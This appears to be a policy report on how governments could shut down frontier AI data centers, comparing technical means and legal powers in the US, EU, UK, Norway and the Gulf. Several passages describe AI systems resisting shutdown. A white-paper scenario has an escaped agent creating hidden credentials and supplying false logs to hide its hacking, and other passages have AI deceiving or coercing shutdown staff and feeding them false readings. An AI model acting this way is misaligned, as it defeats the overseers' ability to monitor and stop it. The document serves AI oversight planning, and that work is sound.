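The other governments in the example have much less power to act alone. The Emirates could stop a tenth of the project, and Norway and the United Kingdom could each stop a twentieth. China would be better placed if the developer were Chinese, because it could give orders to the company's managers. If the managers refused or lost control, China would need help in Southeast Asia.

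## How can a host government halt a data center?

The surest way for a host government to halt a data center is to have the operator's staff switch off the machines, or to send in officers and technicians if the staff refuse. Cutting grid power is less certain to work, because most large data centers have backup generators and some are getting their own power plants. A cloud company can suspend the developer's account, and internet carriers can cut the site's network links, though both steps leave the machines on. Controls built into the chips could in theory stop them remotely, but most such controls are still proposals.

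The table lists these means, starting with those that depend most on the companies' cooperation. The times are rough estimates and assume that officials have already found the right building and have the legal power to act. Finding the building or getting that power could take far longer than the step itself.

| Means | Who carries it out | Time | What it stops | What can keep running | Other harm |
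|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to the operator | The operator's staff | Minutes to hours | Every machine the staff switch off | Copies at other sites | Little, if staff can spare other customers' machines |
| Account suspension | The cloud company | Minutes | The developer's programs on that company's chips | Programs under accounts nobody has linked to the developer | The developer's customers lose service |
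| Network cut | Internet carriers and the operator | Hours | Outside use and communication | All computing inside the building | Other tenants go offline |
| Grid cut | The utility or grid operator | Minutes | Supply from the grid | Anything on backup or on-site power | Disturbance to the grid, and to other tenants |
| Entry | Police and technicians | Hours | Everything in the building | Copies at other sites | Risk to staff and equipment |
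| Chip controls | Whoever holds the chips' keys | Minutes, if the chips had them | The chips that have the control | All other chips | An error or a hacker could disable the wrong chips |

### An order to the operator

The operator's staff can reach every machine in the building. They can stop the programs, then shut down the machines, then cut the power. This order protects stored data and allows a restart if the alarm was false. They can also leave other customers' machines on if they know which ones the developer uses. In a colocation data center, where several companies rent space for their own equipment, the operator may know which tenant has which rows of machines but not whose programs run on them.

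In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) rank six responses to an AI system that has escaped control, from mildest to most severe: detecting it, revoking its access, shutting down the model, shutting down the facility, cutting the networks and cutting grid power. They expect a shutdown by the operator to fail if the operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised by the AI system. A court order could compel an unwilling operator, but would take time.

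A compromised operator is harder to deal with because its staff may believe they are helping with the shutdown. A capable AI system could deceive or coerce the people who would order the shutdown, interfere with the computers that carry it out, or feed staff false readings that show nothing wrong. A host government would therefore want evidence from outside the operator's systems that the machines had stopped. The utility's meter can show that a site has stopped drawing power from the grid, but the site may have switched to its own generators.

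Developers are building their own ways to shut down their AI systems. OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios, which adds that a strong AI system runs across many machines and has no single plug to pull. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to restrict, throttle, suspend or shut down their models, and would fine them up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The bill had stalled by September, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026).

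If an AI system has got around the developer's controls, an operator that can switch off its data center without the developer's software is a better safeguard than any of these tools.

### Suspension by the cloud company

If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company can revoke the developer's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let its programs run. This takes minutes and affects no other customer directly. It doesn't work where the developer owns the machines, as SpaceXAI does at Colossus 2.

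The cloud company's engineers may also work in another country, so a host government may depend on a foreign company to halt machines inside its own borders. The government could order the company's local branch to help, but that branch may not have the necessary access.

Suspending accounts doesn't stop a program that runs under an account nobody has connected to the project. Colgan and colleagues report that AI agents in tests have already acquired credentials their operators didn't know about. If an agent has used such credentials to rent machines under another customer's name, closing the developer's account doesn't affect those machines. Barnett and colleagues suggest strict identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and online work platforms, which would make it harder for a rogue system to rent machines or hire people. Those checks would have to be in place before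 the emergency.

### Cutting the network

Cutting a data center's outside connections stops customers from using the model, stops agents inside from attacking computers elsewhere, and keeps the weights from being sent out over the network. But the machines keep computing, so a training run that fits in one building can continue, and so can agents that need nothing from outside.

A large data center usually has network links from several companies. Disconnecting it would require action by parties including transit providers, which carry traffic between networks; internet exchanges, where networks meet; and the building's operator. Colgan and colleagues warn that missing a single link would be a problem, and they consider American legal powers to order a disconnection ill-suited, untested or both.

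Cutting the network may also prevent the developer or the cloud company from stopping its programs by remote command. A government would do better to let a willing company send that command first, unless the risk of the system spreading in the meantime is too great.

A host could also restrict a data center's network links without cutting them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow link to the rest of the data center. These chips could still serve customers but couldn't contribute efficiently to a large training run, because training moves far more data between chips than serving customers does.

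According to the paper, this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the developer's code, though inspectors would need to visit and monitor the site. It would suit a long agreement to limit training better than a sudden emergency, because a system that is already dangerous could keep running on those 128 chips.

### Cutting power from the grid

The Brown white paper is the most detailed study of this step. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an AI system escaped control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut its power quickly. They consider the courts the most realistic way to compel a shutdown and call disconnection from the grid "at best a weak backstop".

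The obstacle to cutting off a data center's power is mainly legal. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules were written without considering that an industrial site might need to be disconnected urgently because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. Getting a court order could take long enough for the AI agent to copy itself elsewhere.

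The white paper's scenario involves a moderately dangerous system on machines that officials can identify. A mid-sized company licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space in a colocation data center. The model's original developer has a contract with the company but doesn't control the adapted agent or the machines, so it can't shut the agent down.

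Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates more credentials under the company's verified billing account, and nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders. The company's monitoring shows none of this because the agent supplies false logs.

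By this point, revoking its access and shutting down the model have both failed. The authors give four reasons why officials might reach this stage:

- The developer is unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons.
- The developer is unable to act because the system is operating on its own.
- The system has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it.
- Nobody can agree quickly enough that the system is out of control.

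All four could occur together without any bad luck, they argue, because a hostile system would try to bring them about.

The paper identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail. They include difficulty finding the machines that run the agent, on-site power that keeps those machines going, and uncertainty about the law and which institution should act. The paper also criticizes current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

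The conclusion covers only American authority and cases in which the agent can't quickly re-establish itself elsewhere. The scenario also involves only a moderate danger, partly because officials facing a threat to civilization might quickly set legal obstacles aside. A frontier project at its developer's own large sites would be easier to find than the rented machines in the scenario, and the developer would normally have more control over those sites. But backup power would be just as much of a problem, and that problem doesn't depend on American law.

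### Batteries, generators and on-site power plants

When the grid fails, a typical large data center switches to batteries within a fraction of a second. They last for minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start. The generators can run for as long as they have fuel, and sites often store enough for a day or more. Not every AI site has enough generators for all its chips, since a training run can resume from a checkpoint after an outage. A host government can use generator permits to estimate how much of a site could stay on without grid power.

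Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. This can happen to many data centers at once. In July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia disturbed the supply, and about 60 data centers switched to their backup systems almost together, according to the grid reliability body that investigated. About 1,500 MW of demand left the grid, nearly as much as all the American sites of the hypothetical project would use. Grid voltage rose, and operators had to lower it. Data center staff later reconnected the sites by hand.

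This suggests that abruptly cutting grid power to a very large site could disturb the supply to other users while the AI system kept running. A utility can reduce the disturbance by lowering the site's supply in steps, but that gives the operator more time to start generators.

Governments sometimes want data centers to stop drawing power from the grid but keep running. During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centers to use their backup generators so that residents would have more power for air conditioning (Hale 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

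Some planned data centers would not depend on the grid. Pomerantz (2026), in *Keep Data Centers On The Grid*, cites reports that Amazon is developing a 7.6 GW data center in West Texas that would run on its own gas plant, about 30 miles from a similar project of roughly 2 GW by Microsoft and the oil company Chevron. Both are still plans, but together they would have almost half the total power of the 99 sites in Epoch's November database. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* finds that off-grid projects need many of the same scarce components as projects on the grid, so they could face delays too.

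Other developers are adding generators at their sites. Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in on-site gas turbines, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. RAND distinguishes permanent on-site equipment from "bridge power", which runs a site until it gets full service from the grid. Either kind can keep machines on after a utility disconnects them. Official records may miss some of these generators. In Memphis, SpaceXAI allegedly ran gas turbines without permits to power its first Colossus supercomputer (The Atlantic, *Inside the Dirty, Dystopian World of AI Data Centers*, 2026).

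At a site with its own power plant, the government would need the plant's staff, or perhaps its gas supplier, to cut the power. If the same company owns the plant and the data center, the government again depends on the operator or on its own officers.

### Rules for disconnecting large users

Some grid rules already require large data centers to be ready for disconnection. The best-known example is Texas's Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, which covers users of 75 MW or more that connect after 2025. Before they connect, their utility must have a procedure and equipment to cut their supply when the grid operator orders blackouts to prevent a wider collapse. Earlier in a shortage, the grid operator can tell large users to reduce their demand or switch to backup generators.

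The legislature wrote the law to protect the electricity supply. Switching off a data center's computers or running them on diesel frees up the same amount of power for homes and hospitals, but only switching them off helps with an AI shutdown. The law also leaves out sites that connected earlier, which probably include at least the first buildings at OpenAI's Abilene site.

A contract in Georgia has a similar purpose. OpenAI plans a campus there that will need about 3,200 MW, and Georgia Power will be able to cut its supply by up to 1,000 MW when demand is high, according to NetNewsLedger's *OpenAI offers to reduce data-centre demand when power grids are strained* (2026). The remaining 2,200 MW would be more than the whole hypothetical project uses. OpenAI says it will seek agreements for its future American campuses that specify how much power each can cut, how fast and for how long.

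The equipment could still be useful in an AI emergency, because a utility that has installed and tested a remote switch can act faster than one that must first send a crew. A host government could also require data centers to stop their chips when the utility sends a signal, even if they are running on their own generators. But none of these rules was written for AI emergencies, and using the switch in one would need separate legal authority.

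### Entering the site

Unlike the other measures, sending officers and technicians into a data center lets a government shut off the grid supply and the generators together, check that the machines have stopped, and take custody of the drives that hold the weights. The officers can also stay to prevent a restart. Entry is therefore the strongest option against an operator that refuses to act or that the AI system has deceived.

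Shutting down a data center on site takes longer than sending a remote command. Even if the police arrive within an hour, they need people who know the building, because an abrupt or careless shutdown can damage cooling and electrical equipment and endanger staff. The operator's own technicians are the easiest to find. A host government that expects them to refuse would need to have others ready, and few police forces employ people with the necessary training.

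Officers also have to know which building to enter. The emergency measures listed by Barnett and colleagues include tracking down the hardware a rogue system is running on, for instance through its internet address. They expect this to range from easy, if the system is in a few known data centers, to effectively impossible. If the system has spread to personal computers, they can suggest only extreme measures for further research, such as shutting down parts of the power grid or using weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, which would do enormous damage to everyone else.

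Inspecting data centers before an emergency would make it quicker to enter them during one. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Governments could start these inspections immediately, since they require only access and no new technology. Scher and Thiergart argue more broadly that physical access can often replace technical tools that don't exist yet.

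### Controls built into chips

A control inside the chip would solve some of these problems, because it would work with any power source and officials wouldn't have to enter the building. Researchers have proposed three main kinds of control, which differ in what they can stop.

A location check shows roughly where a chip is. The chip exchanges messages with servers in known places, and because no signal can travel faster than light, a quick reply means the server is near. The chip signs its messages with a secret key. Anyone who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so the method needs well-protected hardware. Even a perfect location check would only help officials find chips, not shut them down.

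An expiring license is a digital permission that a chip would need in order to run. To shut down a project, the issuer would refuse to renew its chips' licenses, and the chips would stop when their current licenses ran out. This would work even if the network were cut, but it could take days or weeks if the licenses lasted that long. Remote disabling would stop a chip on command, as long as the command could reach it.

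What exists on installed chips in late 2026 appears to be very limited:

- **Location checks** are optional. Nvidia announced software in December 2025 that customers can install to estimate which country a chip is in. It isn't a compulsory control that works against an owner who wants to hide the chip.
- **Expiring licenses** that govern whether an AI chip runs at all are a proposal.
- **Remote disabling** inside the chip is also a proposal. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switch, and argued that they shouldn't have one because hackers could abuse it.

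A cloud company can switch off its own servers remotely, but that control is not built into the chip or held by a government.

Barnett and colleagues rated the readiness of many measures in July 2025. "High" means that no technological hurdle remains, "medium" means that a measure still needs significant work, and "low" means that it has no working prototype or that important parts are undefined.

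| Measure | Readiness, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors | High |
| Periodic inspections of data centers | High |
| Continuous monitoring by inspectors or cameras | High |
| Controls at the level of the data center, such as kill switches and limits on links | High |
| Moving AI chips into a small number of registered data centers | Medium |
| Security for model weights | Medium |
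| Location tracking built into chips | Low |
| Limits on use built into chips | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting use through software | Low |

A high rating doesn't mean that anyone has put the measure in place. The ratings are also preliminary and predate Nvidia's location software. Still, the pattern is useful to a government choosing what to prepare, because the measures it could adopt soonest involve buildings and records rather than new chips.

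Some controls could be added to chips already in use. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and decide which other chips it can exchange data with. A protective case could destroy the chip if somebody tampered with it. In November 2024 they thought one version could be ready in less than two years. Even if engineers met that schedule, somebody would still have to fit the processors to the installed chips, with the owners' consent.

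Where chips need permission to run, the host government might not be the one that grants it. If an American company designed the chips and issued the permissions, the United States could stop the chips without asking the host. That would make a coordinated shutdown faster, but it would also give other governments a reason to oppose the technology.

### Sudden losses in the Gulf

The Iranian drone strikes of March 2026 show what happens to ordinary cloud services when data centers fail without warning. Drones directly hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged equipment at a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

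While fighting a fire at one Emirati data center, the fire department shut off both the building's outside power supply and its generators. Local emergency services can therefore cut backup power, which a utility alone can't do. In this case, though, they had an unusually clear reason to act, and nobody at the site wanted the machines to stay on.

Amazon divides its data centers in a region into groups so that services can survive the loss of one group. In the Emirates the damage affected two of the three groups, and many services in the region failed. Customers including banks and payment companies reported problems. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions and restore it from backups stored elsewhere. Those that already had copies abroad could recover quickly, while others had to wait or rebuild.

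An AI project would probably fare better than most of these customers. It would have copies of its model at several sites and could send requests from the Gulf to machines in Texas if enough were free. A training run at the lost site could resume elsewhere from its last checkpoint if the developer had stored it off-site. The strikes suggest that stopping one site would interrupt the project without ending it, though they hit general cloud services, and a frontier project might respond differently.

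A shutdown could also harm organizations outside the AI project. An order to switch off a shared building in Abu Dhabi would stop a bank's machines there along with the AI system. According to the Indian Express, power grids and financial systems are highly interconnected, so a failure in one may spread. Barnett and colleagues recommend fail-safe mechanisms in markets, grids and supply chains to contain damage that AI systems cause. Organizations that depend on a frontier model would need similar protection against suddenly losing it. The host could limit the harm by requiring operators to keep a current list of which machines serve which customers, so that staff or officers could switch off only the project's machines.

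## Who has the legal power to order a shutdown?

No American official clearly has the legal power to order a frontier project to stop training and inference. British, Norwegian and French officials have general emergency or security powers that could cover a data center in their own country, but these powers are untested against an AI project. The European Commission can take a model off the European market but can't close a data center. In the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, the rulers could probably halt a site within hours, unless they have given up jurisdiction over it.

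The table compares the strongest existing powers. The times are rough estimates of how soon an official could issue an order, and carrying it out would take longer.

| Jurisdiction | Who may order | Against whom | Trigger | How fast | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The president, or the Commerce or Energy Secretary, under separate laws | Exporters, users of foreign-linked property, manufacturers or utilities, depending on the law | An export risk, a foreign threat, a defense need or an attack on the grid | At once for export orders; hours to weeks for others | Federal courts, though only narrowly for export orders |
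| European Union | European Commission | The provider of a general-purpose model | When "necessary and appropriate", normally after an evaluation | Probably weeks | EU courts; a lawsuit doesn't automatically suspend the measure |
| EU member state (France as the example) | The prefect, who represents the state locally | Anyone whose property or services the emergency requires | An urgent threat to public safety | Hours | An administrative judge, within 48 hours in urgent cases |
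| United Kingdom | Ministers, through emergency regulations | Anyone | A threat of serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security | Possibly the same day | Courts; Parliament must approve within seven days |
| Norway | The cabinet, under the Security Act | Anyone | A more than insignificant risk to national security | Hours to days | Courts |
| United Arab Emirates | The rulers and security agencies | Anyone, including state-linked companies | Wide discretion | Probably hours | Little in practice |
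| Saudi Arabia | The king and those acting for him | Anyone, including state-owned companies | A danger to the kingdom; wide discretion | Probably hours | Little in practice |

### Existing American powers

The US Congress hasn't passed a law on stopping AI systems. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, gives AI security tasks to five senior officials, but Perez notes that it puts none of them in the lead and doesn't specify who may halt a model. Officials would have to use laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

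U.S. officials can act fastest under export law. The Commerce Department can send a company a letter imposing a license requirement that takes effect immediately, as it did with Anthropic in June. Congress also exempted export decisions from the general law on court review of agency actions. But export law gives officials no clear power over what an American company does within the United States.

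The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president prohibit the use of property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. The president must first declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. An American system that escaped its developer's control in Texas would fit that description poorly. The law would apply more clearly if a Chinese developer were renting the chips, or if a foreign government had stolen the weights. The act also exempts "informational materials". That exemption helped persuade a federal judge in September 2020 to block a ban on new TikTok downloads, hours before it was due to take effect. An AI developer could make the same argument about its model's answers.

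The Defense Production Act lets the president put defense contracts ahead of other work and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. The Commerce Department's rules under the act include orders to stop making a product or to use a facility for something else. In theory, the president could reassign a project's chips to defense work, displacing the developer's programs. But the act's power to control civilian markets is meant for scarce and critical materials, and the developer would argue that leaving chips idle does nothing for defense supply. The criminal penalty is also small for a company of this size, at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison for those responsible. Most of the act expires unless Congress periodically renews it.

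The electricity laws are even less direct. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Energy Secretary can order companies to generate or deliver power during a shortage, the opposite of what a shutdown requires. Section 215A deals with attacks on the grid, including cyberattacks. Once the president has declared a grid security emergency, the secretary can order utilities to protect the grid for up to 15 days at a time. The secretary could plausibly order a utility to disconnect a known data center if an AI system there were attacking the grid, but could not do so if the system were attacking banks instead.

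A president might also act first and let the courts decide later. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that he had no authority to do so. In an AI emergency, officials could shut down every American site in far less than eight weeks, but a judge could suspend their order within days.

Perez describes such a suspension from 2010, when the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. A court blocked the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court later held that this was not contempt. An order against one AI project, supported by specific evidence about its system, would be easier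 to defend than an order against the whole industry.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), is the bill that comes closest to filling this gap. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23. Under the sponsors' July 13 draft, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to stop inference, cut off users or shut down a system, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

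The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, meaning one of four things:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something that its developer or operator didn't intend, and at least 10 people die or the damage reaches $100 million.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from the tools that monitor it or shut it down.
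- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for instance by changing its safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without permission.

The last of these is so broad that an agent that ignored its operator's instructions at a power plant might qualify even if nobody was hurt. But each of the four counts only after it has happened. A model that obeyed its developer while improving itself too fast for anyone to oversee wouldn't qualify, so the bill covers loss of control but not the other kind of emergency described in the first section.

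The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws, and the bill limits the term to tests in a controlled environment. It doesn't define "other structured testing". The exclusion might cover the July attack on Hugging Face, which began as an internal OpenAI test. One could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents reached the open internet, because the environment was no longer controlled. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that it was still a structured test. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Ted Lieu's office, 2026) cites the attack as one of two incidents the bill addresses, so the sponsors clearly want to cover such cases and should say so in the text.

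The bill does not make clear whether it covers training. Three of the four actions it lists concern inference or users' access. The fourth, shutting the technology down, could include stopping a training run, and the list isn't exhaustive. But the bill covers only systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, so it would not cover a new model early in training. S.B. 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, was clearer. Perez notes that its "full shutdown" included the training run, the model and every derivative the developer controlled.

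The bill may also fail to cover unreleased models. It applies to a company that operates a covered system, offers "such technology" to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means one particular model, the bill misses every model that a company uses only internally. It would also have missed Claude Fable 5, which came out in June and so earned nothing in 2025. Since Lieu's office names Fable 5 as a reason for the bill, a court might prefer a looser reading, under which a company that sells older models is covered for its new ones too. On either reading, a developer that sells nothing is exempt. To close these gaps, the secretary could change both definitions by regulation, and would have to do so within 90 days of enactment.

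The order would bind the company rather than a building, so it could probably cover inference that an American developer runs in Norway. However, American courts presume that a law applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise, and the bill mentions foreign territory only where it grants the power to investigate. The government could reply that an order to managers in San Francisco is domestic, wherever their commands take effect. The bill might also cover a cloud company that sells a developer's model, but it wouldn't cover a landlord, a local operator or a utility. It wouldn't allow officials to enter a site and turn off the machines themselves, and they could inspect the site only after the company had confirmed that it had obeyed.

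The procedure favors the government. A developer would have to obey as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and activity records, and confirm that it had carried out the order. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The developer could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. It could try to delay the order there, because the bill doesn't forbid the court to suspend it.

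The fines are up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations, such as failing to maintain a means of shutdown. But the secretary could impose them only after a hearing, which would be too late to affect the emergency. The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction sooner. The bill also exempts a technical defect that the developer corrects within 30 days of discovering it, so a developer whose shutdown command failed when it was needed might avoid a fine by repairing it in that time.

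As of early October, the bill had not become law, and the last step Perez recorded was its referral to a House subcommittee. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

### California's proposal

On November 16, a California state agency proposed letting the state halt dangerous AI models, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

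This trigger is better suited to a fast emergency than the one in H.R. 9917, because officials wouldn't have to wait for an incident. Several leading developers are also based in California, so the state's orders would reach their managers directly. But the proposal isn't binding, and officials couldn't use it until the legislature passed a law. For now, California's main frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents (within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) but doesn't let the recipient of the report stop the system.

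### What the EU can do, and what it leaves to member states

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with the act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. General-purpose models include frontier models. The act calls this a "request", but Perez notes that a provider that ignores it faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

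A withdrawal under Article 93, the weakest of the four levels of stopping, would affect only customers in the EU. The developer could still train at a European site or use it to serve customers elsewhere. The act also exempts research and development on a model before its release, so the Commission would have little authority over a dangerous model that had never left the company. The procedure is also slow, because the Commission would normally evaluate the model and talk to the provider first.

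The AI Act requires a "stop button" for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. But the Act places these duties on companies, and Perez points out that no public authority has the power to press the button. National regulators can order a company to correct or withdraw a system that breaks the rules, and the company has at most 15 working days to comply.

Only a member state can send officers into a data center, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and the Commission has no police. In France, a prefect can requisition property and services and order any other useful measure when public safety urgently requires it. That could plausibly include ordering a data center's technicians to switch off its machines. The operator could challenge the order before an administrative judge, who must rule within 48 hours in the most urgent procedure.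 Other member states have their own police and emergency laws, so shutting down a project with sites in France, Finland and Germany would take three sets of national orders, even though the AI Act covers all three countries.

### The United Kingdom and the rejected amendment

Part 2 of Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows the government to make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or, through war or terrorism, national security. Damage to human welfare includes disruption to communications or to the supply of money, food or energy. The regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament can do, including allow property to be taken or destroyed. If there isn't time for the usual procedure, a senior minister can make them alone. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though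 ministers can then make new ones.

Britain's emergency powers would probably cover a shutdown of the hypothetical project's 100 MW there if the danger was clear. But ministers must show that the measure is urgent, necessary and proportionate, and they avoided using these powers even in the COVID-19 pandemic. They would also be drafting the rules during the emergency, and no operator would have installed equipment or practiced a shutdown beforehand.

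Some members of the UK Parliament want the government to have a specific power to shut down data centers in an emergency. In early September, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would grant this power. He called it a "vital safety net" against a runaway system (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*).

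An earlier House of Commons amendment, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), shows how such a power could work. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed it with the support of eleven other MPs from several parties. The Secretary of State could order the shutdown of a whole data center or of an AI system in it. If the operator disobeyed, officials could close the premises and turn off the machines, a power that H.R. 9917 does not grant. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the order or award compensation. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the government and take part in regular exercises.

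Sobel's trigger has a gap similar to the one in the American bill. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped compromise an important computer network and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The system would also have to be available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services. A model still in training, or used only internally by its developer, would not meet that test.

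The government rejected the Lords' proposal on September 11. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026), a spokesperson gave several reasons:

- Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and blocking access to models there wouldn't stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere.
- Companies are responsible for developing their products safely.
- The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, is already preparing for emerging risks.
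- The bill will improve the cyber security of essential services, including data centers.

Officials added that they were considering more targeted measures.

Britain couldn't stop a foreign project alone, as the first objection holds. But that objection is about British users' access to models, while the amendment would also stop machines on British soil. If a system could continue elsewhere, that is a reason for other countries to adopt similar powers, and doesn't show that Britain is better off without one. Relying on companies also provides no way to handle a case in which the developer has lost control.

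The government has since proposed other powers in the same bill. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) includes a government clause that would let ministers tell certain organizations to disable equipment or stop using a service if its supplier creates a national security risk. Ministers could use this power to make a hospital or an electricity company stop using a dangerous model. The clause applies less well to a data center, because the AI developer is usually the data center's customer rather than its supplier.

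Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October the British government sought authority over AI companies anywhere in the world, with wide discretion to inspect them and test their products. Inspections would help officials collect evidence before an emergency, but the power to inspect would not by itself let them order a shutdown.

### Norway

Norway isn't in the EU, so the AI Act can apply there only through the European Economic Area agreement and Norwegian legislation. Norway's most useful law for a shutdown is probably the Security Act, which lets the cabinet stop an activity that poses more than an insignificant risk to national security, even if the activity is otherwise legal. In 2021 the government used this law to block the sale of Bergen Engines, which supplies the Norwegian navy, to a Russian-controlled company.

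The decision to stop the sale took weeks, and stopping a running data center is harder. Still, the law is worded broadly enough to cover a project whose system threatened essential services. Norway has also required data center operators to register with the authorities since 2025, so the government would know which company to contact, though it might not know which developer's programs were running there.

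### The Gulf states and data embassies

Formal law is a less useful guide in the Gulf monarchies, because the people who would order a shutdown also control many of the companies that would carry it out. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs G42, which is building Stargate UAE. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both Humain, the Saudi AI company, and the sovereign wealth fund that owns it. Saudi Arabia's Basic Law also lets the king take urgent measures against a danger to the kingdom. An operator in either country would be very unlikely to go to court to resist a shutdown order from the country's leaders.

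The same concentration of power means a few people could decide to keep a site running, and an outside government couldn't count on a court or regulator to overrule them.

A "data embassy" could limit the host country's power to order a shutdown. It is a data center, or part of one, where the host agrees that another state's law applies, somewhat as it does for a diplomatic mission. Estonia set up the first one under a 2017 agreement with Luxembourg, where it keeps backups of government records. Luxembourg's officials need Estonia's consent to enter the premises. A 2018 Bahraini law puts foreign customers' data in Bahrain's data centers under the law of the customer's own country. That law concerns data, so it doesn't clearly prevent Bahrain from turning off the machines.

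Saudi Arabia published a much broader draft, the Global AI Hub Law, in April 2025. It described three kinds of hub:

- A private hub would be for a foreign government's own use.
- An extended hub would be run by a company under a foreign state's law.
- A virtual hub would let a Saudi provider store customers' data under the law of a chosen foreign state.

It is unconfirmed whether the draft had become law by December 2026, so it is unsafe to assume it is in force.

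If the United States were the foreign state, such a hub could make it easier to shut down an American project, because American orders would apply there directly. If the foreign state were a third country, its consent might be needed as well as the host's. The host would usually still control the power lines outside the fence, but cutting the power could breach its agreement. Much would depend on whether the host had kept a right to enter in an emergency.

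### Is legal authority the missing part?

Perez's survey of forty AI laws, standards and company frameworks suggests that this lack of authority is common. Seven of the forty contain a binding requirement to stop: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and a Vietnamese law. Most of these requirements target a service or its users. The California law, for instance, requires a developer to revoke a customer's license if the customer has disabled the feature that labels AI-generated content.

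Only three of the seven provide a way to stop a running system. The EU leaves this to companies. One of the Korean laws lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, but doesn't specify which agency should act. Vietnam's law is the clearest, and it gives duties to developers and a separate power to the state. None of the forty covers the servers, the chips or the power supply.

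Perez's study of 1,213 past incidents shows that authority alone may not be enough to stop a system. In 340 of the 972 incidents that nobody stopped, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but the legal authority was missing in 506 cases and the technology in 126. For systems that act over many steps with little supervision, however, the gap was technical in 30 cases out of 35.

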